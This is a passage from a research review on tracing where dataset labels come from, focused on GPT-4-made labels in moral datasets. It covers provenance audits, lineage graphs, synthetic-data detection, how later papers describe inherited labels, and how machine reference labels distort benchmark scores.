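A test can also carry machine labels into new results without any training. Chiu, Lee and colleagues used LitmusValues to study whether a model's moral leanings predict how well it reasons. LitmusValues ranks 16 values by how strongly a model's choices favour them. It comes from the paper on AIRiskDilemmas, in which Claude named the values behind each action. A tested model's apparent preference for care over truthfulness therefore depends partly on which values Claude assigned to the actions the model chose.

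They calculated 32 correlations between these rankings and the MoReBench scores, and none was statistically significant. They conclude that the two are unrelated, though with only 14 models a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. Errors in Claude's value labels would also tend to hide a real correlation. MoReBench's criteria come from philosophers, but this finding also depends on Claude's labels.

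Handoko and colleagues suggest using MoReBench's rubrics to train models to reason better, by rewarding reasoning that meets the criteria. Philosophers wrote the criteria, but at the scale of training, a model would almost certainly have to judge whether each response met them. The trained model would then learn from the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and a record that listed only "expert-written rubrics" as the training data would leave out the judge.

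## Audits that trace where datasets came from

A reader can usually find out who labelled a single dataset from two or three papers, but tracing a collection with hundreds of sources takes far more reading. Researchers have made several attempts, one mostly by hand, two with language models and one by comparing the data row by row. All of them studied data for training models and none focused on moral judgment, so their results apply to moral datasets only indirectly.

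### The Data Provenance Initiative

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, carried out the largest manual audit. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 datasets. Developers use these collections for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on examples of the behavior they want. A journal version followed in 2024, and the initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video.

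The team recorded three groups of fields for each dataset.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, paper, description, pages on hosting sites, collection it belongs to |
| Content | Languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format, date |
| Provenance | Licences, original sources of the text, creators' institutions, attribution, citations and downloads |

Some of this information was already on the web. People supplied other fields, and volunteers went through about 500 papers to find the original sources of the text. The team used GPT-4 to help with the rest. To fill in the topics, for example, the team gave it 100 examples from a dataset and had it list up to ten topics. The audit therefore contains some machine labels, and the team says which fields they are in.

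A summary table shows whether each collection's text came from people on the web, from models, or from both, and marks separately whether any of it came from OpenAI's models. The team also classed individual datasets as synthetic or not. Of the datasets with a non-commercial or academic-only licence, 45.5% were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use and 13.6% of those with no licence. Weighted by the size of each licence class, these figures mean that about a fifth of all the datasets were synthetic.

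The difference between the classes comes partly from how they were defined. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Longpre and colleagues counted those terms as a non-commercial licence. A dataset made with GPT-4 could therefore fall into the non-commercial class even if its creators wanted to allow commercial use.

The team was mainly concerned with licences, and could measure how much information about them had gone missing. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers post or list datasets, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the team checked the papers and repositories, only about 30% still had none. On Hugging Face, 1,289 datasets had no licence listed, and the team found one for 894 of them. Another 175 had a licence on Hugging Face that the team couldn't trace to the creators. Contributors had often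 mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

This audit did not compare what creators had disclosed about their labels with what the hosting sites showed, so these figures are only an analogy for the loss of authorship, not an estimate of how often it happens. The analogy is encouraging in that creators' statements often survive somewhere, and a patient person can find them. But a licence usually covers a whole dataset and often has a standard name, such as MIT or CC BY. There is no standard phrase for "GPT-4 chose the labels and people wrote the scenarios", and who did what can change from row to row.

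Longpre and colleagues report more generally that large collections rarely list where their text first came from and cite only the papers, so the original sources are often lost or little known after several rounds of repackaging.

The audit also leaves out much of the material that matters for moral testing. It covers fine-tuning data and excludes datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with a section of moral scenarios. The larger collections may still contain moral datasets, but the published summaries don't have a category for them.

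Even for a dataset the audit covers, a synthetic flag doesn't always show who gave the labels. ValuePrism and DailyDilemmas would both correctly get the OpenAI mark, though people wrote the situations in ValuePrism and GPT-4 wrote those in DailyDilemmas. The team recorded OpenAI output so that developers could exclude it for legal reasons, which doesn't require knowing which field it is in. The team says about 12% of the datasets "were annotated using OpenAI", but that figure may well include datasets in which a model wrote the text and not just the labels, because OpenAI's terms make up 12.3% of the licences the team recorded.

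The team's software can also generate a *Data Provenance Card*, a structured file that, like a bibliography, lists the sources, licences, creators and contents of every dataset a developer has used. Someone who merges two collections can join their cards, whereas a datasheet describes a single dataset and a person has to read it. A card would help most when later users cite only the collection, because it keeps the links to the original papers. It would not have solved the problem in the invented merge of Crowd, Model and Mixed, because that release already named its sources.

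### Language models that read the documentation

Volunteers can't read hundreds of papers every time a batch of new datasets appears. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, gave the reading to agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two of Google's Gemini models, and started with 83 popular datasets. The process runs as follows for each one:

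1. A program confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face and dates it by its upload or its paper, whichever came first. It doesn't trace anything older than 2020.
2. An agent reads the dataset's description page and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch these and cut out the irrelevant parts.
3. Several agents read what remains and list the datasets that went into this one, ignoring any that the creators used only as tests or for comparison. Each entry gives the source, the type of relationship, a confidence level and the supporting evidence.
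4. Another agent combines the lists, matches informal names to official ones, and deletes impossible links, such as a source that is newer than the dataset built from it. The sources then join the queue, and the process starts again with them.

People review the low-confidence entries. The agents built a lineage graph of 430 datasets and 971 links from the 83 starting points.

The graph exposed some duplication that was otherwise hard to see. Open-instruct-v1 included both a dataset called self_instruct and Alpaca, which already drew on self_instruct. Counting only exact matches, Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Of the 83 datasets, 17 had more than 1% redundancy, and the highest figure after open-instruct-v1 was 28%.

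They also found that Caco-1.3M, a training set for mathematics, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in the Omni-MATH test (38%), although its creators never added that test directly. The problems came from two other training sets, which contain 79% and 58% of Omni-MATH. Machine labels could enter a moral dataset in the same way, two steps after anyone last mentioned them. The researchers used the links between datasets to decide where to look, but they had to match the text to count the problems that had been carried over. A lineage graph of moral datasets would have the same limitation, since it could show that GPT-4's labels may be present but not how many there are.

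Each link in the graph also has a type. One type, "synthetic generation", means that a model used the older dataset as seeds for new material. That type would fit the link from Social Chemistry 101 to DailyDilemmas, and it would supply the note about GPT-4 that a plain graph lacks. When the documentation says only that a dataset is "based on" another, an agent makes its best guess or defaults to "direct inclusion", which means that the creators copied the data unchanged. This default is a problem for anyone tracing authorship, because it can record an undocumented change as no change.

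The agents also depend on what creators wrote, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover a source that the creators left out or concealed. In the graph, 212 of the 430 datasets have no recorded source. Some of these are original, some are older than 2020, and others may have sources that nobody reported, but the graph doesn't distinguish between these cases.

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same laboratory in Shanghai, describes an earlier version of the method, used in a platform that compares training datasets by training models on them. That version began with 70 datasets and produced a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links, storing the source, relationship, confidence and evidence for each link. One dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, has 19 direct sources but 435 when the agents trace them all the way back. This is more than the number of datasets in the graph, so the count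 presumably includes some sources more than once.

The two graphs don't fully agree. In both, the longest chain of sources ends in a version of a dataset called OmniThought, but the chain has 11 levels in *OpenDataArena* and nine in the later study. The two versions of OmniThought may have different sources, or the newer agents may have removed mistakes. A graph that language models reconstruct from documentation is an estimate, so its links need checking like any other machine label.

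Both projects sort datasets into mathematics, code, science and general. Neither has a moral category, though some moral data may be filed under "general". The method would transfer fairly easily to moral datasets, because they usually come with a paper that agents could search. The papers on ValuePrism, DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice, for example, all explain what the models did.

### Matching the data row by row

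In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied less on documentation. Their system, ATLAS, traces individual mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Many of these problems have passed through several datasets.

The researchers looked through 30 to 50 examples from each dataset, then put every problem into the same format. A program computed a hash for each problem, a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different for any other. The program then went through the datasets in date order to find where each problem first appeared and which later datasets repeated it. If a problem had no exact match, the program searched for similar wording, and a person judged each candidate. While more than 1% of the problems remained unmatched, the researchers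 looked for sources they had missed and ran the process again.

Huang and colleagues found 1,450,827 problems from 20 original sources and only 4,074 (0.3%) that they couldn't trace to a source. This is a much better recovery rate than documentation alone is likely to give, but it took a lot of manual work. Some older papers and datasets were also no longer available, so they could rarely trace sources back before about 2014.

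By their count, 455,421 of the problems (31%) are synthetic or "weakly synthetic". The count depends on some debatable decisions. They classed 32,227 problems as real-world data, although a person or a machine had reformulated them. They also classed another group of 14,838 as real-world, although part of it looked weakly synthetic. The synthetic group includes DeepMind's mathematics dataset, which a program generated from templates without any language model. To find out how much of the text came from language models, a researcher would have to sort the sources again.

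The first stage of ATLAS could restore the source column of a moral dataset if its builder copied scenarios word for word. It also keeps the answer given each time a problem appears. With moral scenarios, that would reveal cases where crowd workers called an action acceptable and GPT-4 called the same action wrong. Ordinary deduplication deletes these disagreements.

The earliest appearance isn't always the origin, though. Two teams may have independently copied the same Reddit post, and the one that published first would look like the other's source. Rewriting is a bigger obstacle. A search for similar wording can find a mathematics problem with a sentence added, but it might not connect a three-sentence dilemma with its 400-word rewrite in MoReBench.

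An audit of moral data has to trace the label separately from the text, which these audits mostly didn't need to do. Anyone can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so it doesn't matter whether a student or a model worked it out. But when a white lie is labelled "wrong", the meaning of the label depends largely on who judged it. ATLAS assigns its sources to problems, not separately to text and labels.

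### How a flag travels down a graph

Suppose an auditor wants to mark every dataset that may contain machine labels. The six datasets below are invented.

```
Advice ---+
          +--> Pool ---> Hard ---> Exam
Judged ---+                |
                           +-----> Fresh
```

People labelled the dataset Advice, and GPT-4 labelled the dataset Judged. Pool merges the two. Hard keeps the difficult rows from Pool, and Exam is a test that uses the labels in Hard as its reference labels. Fresh also takes its scenarios from Hard, but people labelled them from scratch.

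The auditor flags a dataset if a model gave any of its labels, or if its builder copied labels from a flagged dataset. If the paper on Pool cites Advice by name but describes the rest of the sources as "other public sources", the arrow from Judged to Pool disappears.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Flag with every link recorded | Flag without the link from Judged to Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | People | No | No |
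| Judged | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Pool | Copied from Advice and Judged | Yes | No |
| Hard | Copied from Pool | Yes | No |
| Exam | Copied from Hard | Yes | No |
| Fresh | People | No | No |

One vague phrase makes three datasets look human-labelled. The work done to create Hard and Exam may be perfectly documented, yet nothing in their papers would alert a reader to the problem. The errors also all go in the same direction, because a lost link can wrongly remove a dataset's machine-origin flag but can't wrongly add one. Gaps in the record therefore make the data look more human than they are.

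A third value, "unknown", would prevent this. If nobody can name one of Pool's sources, Pool should be flagged "unknown", and Hard and Exam should inherit that flag just as they would inherit a "yes". The auditor would then at least know which datasets to investigate.

Fresh shows why the type of link matters. If the arrow from Hard meant only "derived from", the auditor would wrongly flag Fresh, even though people gave all its labels. The link types in *Tracing the Roots* wouldn't help much, because they describe how new questions and answers were created, and none means "same items, new human labels".

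Even if a flag for machine labels is copied correctly whenever datasets are merged, it soon stops being informative. If a fifth of all datasets contain machine labels and a builder merges ten at random, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one contains them. Nearly every large collection would have the flag, whether machine labels made up 1% of its rows or 90%.

### Detecting machine text after the record is lost

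When no documents or matching files survive, an auditor can still look for statistical traces. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could tell from a finished model, without seeing its training data, that the data included text from a language model.

Their simplest method relies on the recognisable wording of text written by language models. A classifier trained on machine-written reviews should be more confident when classifying other machine-written reviews. The auditor first collects human-written examples of the task and has a language model write more. The auditor then trains two groups of small classifiers, one on human text only and the other with some machine text, and finds the level of average confidence that best separates the groups. Finally, the auditor runs the suspect classifier on a set of test texts and checks whether its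 average confidence is above or below that level.

With 200 test texts, the method was right 86.8% of the time on average for classifiers of film reviews, news topics and spam, and 88.0% of the time for models that write summaries. That is impressive for an auditor who sees only a model's answers, but it's not enough to settle an individual case. If one classifier in five had trained on synthetic text, and both kinds of error were equally common, only 62% of the classifiers that the method flagged would have trained on it.

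The audit also gives a single yes-or-no verdict for the whole model. A classifier trained on a mixture of human and machine-written data counts as synthetic, and the auditor doesn't learn which part a machine wrote.

A more basic difficulty with moral labels is that the method detects the style of a text, and a one-word label has none. The word "opposes" looks the same whether it came from GPT-4 or a crowd worker. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a language model had written the texts themselves, but people wrote the situations in ValuePrism, so those would look human. GPT-4's explanations might reveal the labels' machine origin, but a later user who keeps only the situations and the support/oppose labels has removed that evidence.

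An auditor could look for machine labels more directly by asking people and GPT-4 to relabel a sample without seeing the old labels. If the old labels match GPT-4's answers much better than the people's, a model probably produced them. But this evidence is weak when the model tends to pick the most popular answer. For the Russian texts about values, people matched the models' label more often than they matched each other, so human labels could easily look machine-made on this test.

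Detection is more useful for checking a claim than for reconstructing a dataset's history. Wu and colleagues mention a California law that requires developers to disclose their training datasets, including any use of synthetic data. If a company said that its moral classifier had learned only from human-written scenarios, strong evidence of machine-written training data would be a good reason to ask for the files. The auditor would need a reference set of moral scenarios known to be human-written, which is another reason to keep records of the older datasets.

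### A record for every row

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, use an example to show why later analysis can't fully replace a record of which text a model worked from. Suppose two datasets contain the same item, labelled with the same source. A model generated the first copy from that source, but it generated the second from a different source and somebody added the label afterwards. Without that record, the two files are identical, and any method that uses only the files must produce the same result for both.

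The same applies to a label, so the labeller's identity has to go into the record at the start.

In the earlier example of the missed wedding, a model expands a sentence into a paragraph and adds that the narrator was in hospital. A record for that row might look like this.

| Step | Result | Who or what did it | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sentence "I missed my sister's wedding" | A forum user | Nothing earlier |
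| 2 | The label "wrong" | A crowd worker who saw no proposed answer | The sentence |
| 3 | A paragraph in which the narrator is in hospital | A language model, with its exact version and prompt | The sentence |
| 4 | The label "wrong" on the paragraph | A script that copied it from step 2 | The sentence |

The last column shows that the crowd worker never read the paragraph. A column with only the word "human" would be accurate but wouldn't show this.

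For synthetic data in general, Chang and Zhu say that such a record should contain a hash of the content, so that any later edit is visible, and identify the source that the generator started from. It should also give the versions of the model and code, the prompt, the settings, the filters the item passed, and the fixed release it belongs to. Links should have types, so that "generated from" and "reviewed as" can't be confused. Missing information should be marked as missing and not replaced with a default, whereas *Tracing the Roots* assigns a default to vague links.

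Moral labels also need entries for the version of the text that the labeller read, as in the table, and for whether the labeller saw a proposed answer first. The second entry distinguishes human labels from human-checked ones.

Complete records are hard to keep. Chang and Zhu audited their own data, synthetic recordings of Japanese care workers handing over to the next shift. All 113 recordings in the sample had a transcript, notes and a list of facts attached, but the researchers couldn't tell exactly what had produced each one. They had stored model names that point to whichever version is current, had not noted the speech software and code for each clip, and had used one checking prompt without a version number. A moral dataset that lists its source only as "GPT-4" also leaves the model version unclear, since OpenAI released several models under that name.

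Dataset makers could use an existing format to record where data came from. *PROV DM*, a provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, has terms for things, the activities that produce or use them, and the agents responsible. In the wedding example, the sentence and the paragraph are things, labelling and rewriting are activities, and the crowd worker and the model's operator are agents.

A builder can still delete the extra columns when merging datasets, and many probably would, because training software often takes only a text and a label. Even then, anyone with the exact original text can recompute its hash and look up the full record in the original release. If someone has translated or rewritten the text, it can be traced this way only if that person recorded the link to the original.

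A complete record also depends on what its makers know. If a crowd worker pastes each scenario into a chatbot and copies the answer, the record will list a human labeller. Even when the record names a model as the labeller, it can't trace the labels any further. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that training on model-generated data adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret. GPT-4, for example, presumably learned to make moral judgments from human-written text, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out who wrote it.

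## How later papers describe inherited labels

Papers that test a model on ValuePrism or DailyDilemmas usually describe the dataset in two or three lines. The description may mention that a language model wrote the scenarios or chose the labels, leave this out, or imply that people did the work. The reviews and audits described so far didn't measure how often each happens.

Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, read a sample of papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts and recorded whether each paper reported who the labellers were, what instructions they had, and whether several people had labelled the same posts independently. The papers varied widely in how much they reported. A 2021 follow-up took a random sample from a much broader range of disciplines. Both studies show that papers left out basic facts about their labels before language models were common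 labellers, so an omission today isn't good evidence that anyone is hiding a model's role. Because both studies are about human-labelled data, they can't show how often papers present machine labels as human.

### A rule for coding the descriptions

To count these descriptions, a researcher needs a rule that two readers would apply the same way. The rule below has three codes and uses invented examples.

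| Code | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin stated | The paper says who or what produced this part of the dataset, in the main text or an appendix | "GPT-4 assigned the labels" |
| Origin not mentioned | The paper uses this part without saying who or what produced it | "We use the 218,000 labels in ValuePrism" |
| Machine work attributed to people | The wording would lead an ordinary reader to think that people produced something a model made | "Annotators labelled each situation" |

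Items and labels get separate codes, because a paper can state the origin of one without stating the origin of the other. The codes apply only to inherited material, so if a team reports that it used GPT-4 to rewrite some dilemmas, that doesn't count as stating who wrote the originals.

A citation alone counts as "not mentioned", since the reader would have to open another paper to find the answer. Words like "everyday", "real-world" and "curated" also count as "not mentioned", because they describe the subject of a scenario or how someone selected it. "Annotator" and "rater" usually mean a person, so they count as attributing the work to people unless the paper indicates otherwise. Some researchers would disagree with this rule, because they also call a model an annotator.

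A paper counts as a reuse only if it trains or tests something on the data. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a moral test built from scenes in a video game, mentions DailyDilemmas only for comparison, so it isn't one of the cases below. An appendix correctly describes DailyDilemmas as 1,360 "GPT-4-generated scenarios", which shows that a single hyphenated word is enough to disclose the origin.

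### Four papers that reuse the datasets

Two of the four papers use ValuePrism. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, train models to predict judgments that people disagree on and try to make the predictions equally reliable for groups with different values. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, test whether prompts based on ethical theories help 12 models choose the right label.

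Shafiei and colleagues use 100 dilemmas adapted from DailyDilemmas to study hidden race and gender cues. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalyse MoReBench and argue that models reason better than its scores indicate.

| Paper | Dataset | Items | Labels or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parappan and Henao | ValuePrism | Not mentioned (people wrote them) | Attributed to people (GPT-4 made them) |
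| Chakraborty and colleagues | ValuePrism | Not mentioned in the dataset description (people wrote them) | Stated, in an appendix (GPT-4 made them) |
| Shafiei and colleagues | DailyDilemmas | Not mentioned in the main text (GPT-4 wrote them) | None inherited; three people labelled the dilemmas again |
| Zhu and Lazar | MoReBench | Not mentioned (models wrote most of them) | Stated (people wrote them) |

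Each of the four papers in the table inherited one part that was wholly or mostly machine-made. One paper states the origin of that part, two don't mention it, and one attributes it to people. The *MoReBench* paper isn't in the table, but it would be a third omission because it doesn't mention that GPT-4 wrote DailyDilemmas.

These counts describe four papers and can't be turned into a rate for the field. The papers are not a random sample, and each reuses one of three datasets. Even in a random sample of four, one false attribution would give a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of below 1% to about 81%.

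Visitors to the Delphi demo wrote ValuePrism's situations, but neither paper that uses ValuePrism credits them when describing the dataset, so the authors don't seem to be leaving out machines in particular. They may mention who made something only when it matters to their argument. Zhu and Lazar, whose whole paper compares human criteria with machine ones, do say who wrote MoReBench's criteria.

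### Two descriptions of ValuePrism's labels

Parappan and Henao write that recent datasets include "rater rationales linked to annotations". Their two examples are ValuePrism and PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots. Later they describe ValuePrism as 31,000 situations with 218,000 annotations, each with a label and a "free-text rationale". A table of examples puts the rights from ValuePrism, such as "Right to life", under a heading that includes "Free-text rater rationale".

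GPT-4 produced all of these annotations, but the paper doesn't mention this, even in its appendices. "Rater" could refer to GPT-4, but the rest of the paper makes that reading unlikely. It is titled *Labels have Human Values* and starts from the theory that people's values guide their behavior, in this case how they annotate. An ordinary reader would conclude that thousands of people had explained their moral judgments.

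In explaining why the data are safe to use, the paper says that the dataset has no information about annotators and no identifiers for human subjects. This is a sign of the labels' true origin, since ValuePrism's labels had no human annotators, but it could also mean that someone removed the information to protect privacy.

Knowing who or what wrote the labels can affect how a reader interprets them. One pair of examples in the table concerns putting an injured animal out of its misery. The right to life is labeled as supporting this, and the right not to suffer as opposing it. The two labels look swapped. A reader who thinks people wrote them might take them for unusual opinions, which the paper is meant to preserve. A reader who knows that GPT-4 wrote them would be more likely to suspect a mistake in copying or coding the labels.

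Chakraborty and colleagues describe the same dataset, which they call Value Kaleidoscope after the original paper, as "GPT-4-labeled moral dilemmas validated by human annotators". This is much better because it names the model and distinguishes labelling from checking. But readers can't tell from "validated" that people checked only a tenth of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues test their models on 18,387 pairs of a value and a situation, and unless these happen to come from the checked part, most of the pairs' labels come from GPT-4 alone.

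The description is in the appendix. The introduction presents an example from this dataset in which a small Llama model gets the label wrong with two simple prompts and right with two more structured ones. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to illustrate that structured prompts help models "mirror human moral reasoning closely". But the "correct" label came from GPT-4, so the example directly shows only that Llama matched GPT-4. People may well agree with that label, since ValuePrism's checkers accepted nearly all the labels they saw.

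This paper correctly receives the best code, "origin stated", under the coding rule. But someone who reads only the introduction would misunderstand what the model had matched. A full study should therefore also record whether a paper's conclusions are consistent with the origin it discloses.

### Scenarios whose writer goes unmentioned

Shafiei and colleagues say that they "build on DailyDilemmas" and disclose that they used GPT-4 to adapt the dilemmas and generate the logic puzzles. Their main text doesn't mention that GPT-4 also wrote the original dilemmas, so a reader could reasonably assume that it was adapting text written by people.

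Zhu and Lazar describe MoReBench as 1,000 moral dilemmas with criteria written by professional philosophers. They repeatedly call the criteria "human-authored". They call the scenarios "carefully curated" but never say, in the main text or the appendices, who wrote them. The most they could have learned from the *MoReBench* paper is that the longer scenarios are synthetic.

Zhu and Lazar include a table with the exact version and role of most of the models they used. Parappan and Henao explain that GPT-4o-mini sorted ValuePrism's entries into ten broad values, and print the prompt they used to summarise groups of entries. In three of the four papers, the authors report their own use of models in detail but don't mention the models used by the dataset's creators. They probably think the creators should report those models, and the creators did so in the original papers.

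The word "human" can also mislead readers when the statement containing it is true. In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that most moral benchmarks use "textual human scenarios", and cite the *DailyDilemmas* paper. They mean scenarios about humans, since their own test is about androids. Someone skimming the introduction could think humans wrote the scenarios, although GPT-4 generated them, as stated plainly in the appendix.

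### Harmless omissions and innocent mistakes

An omission is harmless if a reader who learned the missing fact would draw the same conclusion from the paper. The omission in Shafiei and colleagues' paper is largely harmless because they compare a model's choices on two versions of the same dilemma and score those choices with human labels. The comparison would be much the same whoever wrote the dilemma.

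Zhu and Lazar mostly pass this test too, because the philosophers and the models wrote criteria for the same scenarios. Models might still be better at listing the considerations in a scenario that another model wrote, but the paper doesn't mention that a model wrote these scenarios.

The attribution by Parappan and Henao matters more, because they treat ValuePrism's different labels for a situation as disagreement between people with different values, and measure how well a model preserves "minority opinions". In ValuePrism, though, a minority opinion is a GPT-4 label that differs from most of GPT-4's other labels for the same situation. A reader who knew this might still find the method useful, but would be much less sure that it captured disagreement among people.

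Nothing in the paper suggests that they meant to mislead anyone, and there are several innocent ways to arrive at the wording:

- Many researchers use "annotation" for any label attached to a text, whoever or whatever attached it.
- Crowd workers did review part of ValuePrism, so the dataset really did have human raters. But they mainly answered yes or no to GPT-4's suggestions.
- The heading may come from the method. A general table in the paper lists what a dataset needs, including a "free-text rater rationale", and ValuePrism supplied the text for that column.
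- The method allows for rationales that a language model has inferred afterwards, so Parappan and Henao may not have thought the distinction important.

The third explanation resembles what happens when someone merges datasets. In both cases the data are fitted to columns designed for something else, so the column headings describe the data wrongly.

Authors may also leave out what they know well. Jurgens is an author of both *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* and the paper that introduced UniMoral, a six-language dataset whose scenarios were mostly written by language models. The first paper's appendix names GPT-4 as ValuePrism's labeller but describes UniMoral's scenarios only as "real-world". As with MoReBench, someone on the team knew the full history and presumably thought the citation was enough.

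Readers can use a citation to trace a dataset's origin only if it leads to the right paper. Chakraborty and colleagues also use 148 short stories from a dataset they call MoralCoT. The paper they cite for it is about checking the steps in a model's reasoning, and readers cannot learn from it who wrote or judged the stories.

### New labels that will need careful descriptions

Two of these papers also create labels that other researchers may reuse. Each paper explains clearly how it made its labels, but a short name for either set could easily mislead readers.

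Zhu and Lazar thought many of MoReBench's criteria were too specific. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and proposed a new version of each one it judged too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro then accepted or replaced the new versions. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

The changes can be substantial. One original criterion rewards a response for explaining that refusing medication leaves the therapist without a clear way forward. The revised version rewards it for addressing the practical effects of refusing, such as which treatments remain available. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 with the revised criteria, so the two sets aren't interchangeable.

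Zhu and Lazar call the result "revised human rubrics", which is fair because their paper explains the revision at length. If a later paper shortened this to "human rubrics", it would credit philosophers with 5,043 criteria that language models had reworded. The description "human-written criteria, 44% of them rewritten by language models" would avoid this.

Parappan and Henao used GPT-4o-mini to sort ValuePrism's entries, which GPT-4 had generated, into Schwartz's ten basic values, and they plan to release the results. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of these and accepted 95%. Parappan and Henao call their approach "expert-defined" because an expert devised the ten values. A later paper that called the results "expert value labels" would credit experts with work done by the two models.

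The size of the check is also easy to misreport. The main text mentions a random subset of "3k samples", which could be read as 3,000 for each value. According to the appendix, there were 300 for each value and 3,000 overall.

### How omissions build up

Small losses at each reuse can compound. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of papers repeat a statement about machine origin when the paper they rely on includes it, and that nobody checks earlier sources. After three reuses, the statement would survive in about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

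Some authors go back to the original paper. The last column of the table adds a second invented assumption, that a quarter of authors look up the original when the paper they rely on doesn't state where the labels came from. Those authors learn the origin there and mention it 80% of the time, like others who know it.

| Number of reuses | Statement survives if nobody looks further back | Statement survives if a quarter do |
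|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

If no authors check earlier papers, the statement that the labels came from a machine eventually disappears. If a quarter of authors check, the share of papers that include the statement settles at about half, because as many papers then recover it as lose it. Modest checking therefore makes little difference after two reuses but a very large difference after ten.

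Real chains are less regular. MoReBench reused scenarios from DailyDilemmas, and Zhu and Lazar then took them from MoReBench. MoReBench had already left out the statement that GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, so Zhu and Lazar had no such statement to repeat. Most chains of moral datasets are also still short, because researchers began using language models for this work only in about 2023.

The calculation covers only omissions, not the false attributions they may lead to in later papers. If a description doesn't say who gave the labels, a later author who has to name a source may well write "annotators", because for decades that was nearly always right. The four cases are not enough to tell whether this happens often. Parappan and Henao directly cite the original ValuePrism paper, which names GPT-4 in its abstract, so no earlier omission is needed to explain their wording.

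### A study that could measure the rate

A proper estimate would start with perhaps 30 moral datasets whose original papers state clearly which parts a model made, along with some datasets made entirely by people. If later papers leave out human authors as often as they leave out models, the omissions are a general habit of the field and have little to do with machines.

The researchers would then use a citation index to find every paper that cites one of these datasets, searching under several names because ValuePrism also appears as Value Kaleidoscope. They would discard papers that only mention a dataset, such as *ABHBench*, and draw a random sample from the rest. To estimate a share near one half to within five percentage points, they would need about 385 papers. With the same sample, they could estimate a false attribution rate of 5% to within about two points. Papers by the same team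 tend to use the same wording, so the sample should be somewhat larger.

Two people would read each paper in full, including the appendices and any page describing released data, and code the items and labels independently. At half an hour per paper, this would take them about 385 hours in total. The appendices are essential because a coder who skipped them would have missed the sentence in which Chakraborty and colleagues name GPT-4.

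The coders would know that a model made the labels, which could affect how they read a word like "rater". To avoid this, the researchers could show the relevant passages to other computer scientists who don't know the dataset, and ask whether the labels came from people, a model, or both, or whether it is impossible to tell. If most readers answered "people" and the original paper named a model, the passage would count as a false attribution, whatever its author had meant.

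The study should also record how many reuses separate each paper from the original dataset. Comparing papers at different distances would replace the invented 80% with a measured figure and show how many authors look up the original. The researchers could also email authors whose papers contain omissions or false attributions and ask whether they had known about the model. Some would probably reply that they had known and thought the citation was enough, while others might not have known.

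## What a hidden machine origin does to reported results

A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of items on which it gives the reference label. If people chose the labels, an accuracy of 80% means that the model agreed with them on 80% of the items. If the labels came from GPT-4, the same score measures agreement with GPT-4, and readers can't tell from it alone whether the model agrees with people more or less often than that.

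### Scoring a model against another model's labels

Suppose a test has two labels, "wrong" and "not wrong", and a researcher knows the majority view of a large group of people on every item. Let *a* be the share of items on which the tested model agrees with that majority, and *b* the share on which the reference labels agree with it. An "error" here means a disagreement with the majority, which could itself be mistaken.

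The tested model matches the reference label if both agree with people. It also matches if both disagree with people, because only one other label is left. If the errors are independent, so that the tested model is no likelier to err where the reference errs than anywhere else, the expected score is:

score = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.90, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The researcher would report 74% for a model that agrees with people 80% of the time.

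If the tested model's errors are not independent of the reference's, the score varies with how many errors they share. Suppose that out of 100 items, the tested model errs on 20 and the reference on 10. If they never err on the same item, they disagree on 30 items and the score is 70%. Each shared error raises the score by two points, so if all ten of the reference's errors fall among the model's 20, they disagree on only ten items and the score is 90%.

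This also makes it hard to infer from a published score how often a model agrees with people. Suppose a model scores 85% against labels that agree with people 90% of the time. If the model's errors and the label errors are independent, the model agrees with people about 94% of the time. If nobody knows how the errors overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) applies the same kind of best-case and worst-case analysis to medical models tested against machine labels.

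Independence is a demanding assumption. As *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out, the classical version rules out any shared source of error, and an ambiguous scenario is such a source for almost anyone who reads it. Models that learned from much the same text, or that one company trained in much the same way, share further sources of error.

Shared errors can therefore change a ranking. In the invented test below, the reference labels differ from the majority view on 100 of 1,000 items.

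| Tested model | Agrees with people | Reference errors it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always agrees with people | 100% | 0 of 100 | 90% |
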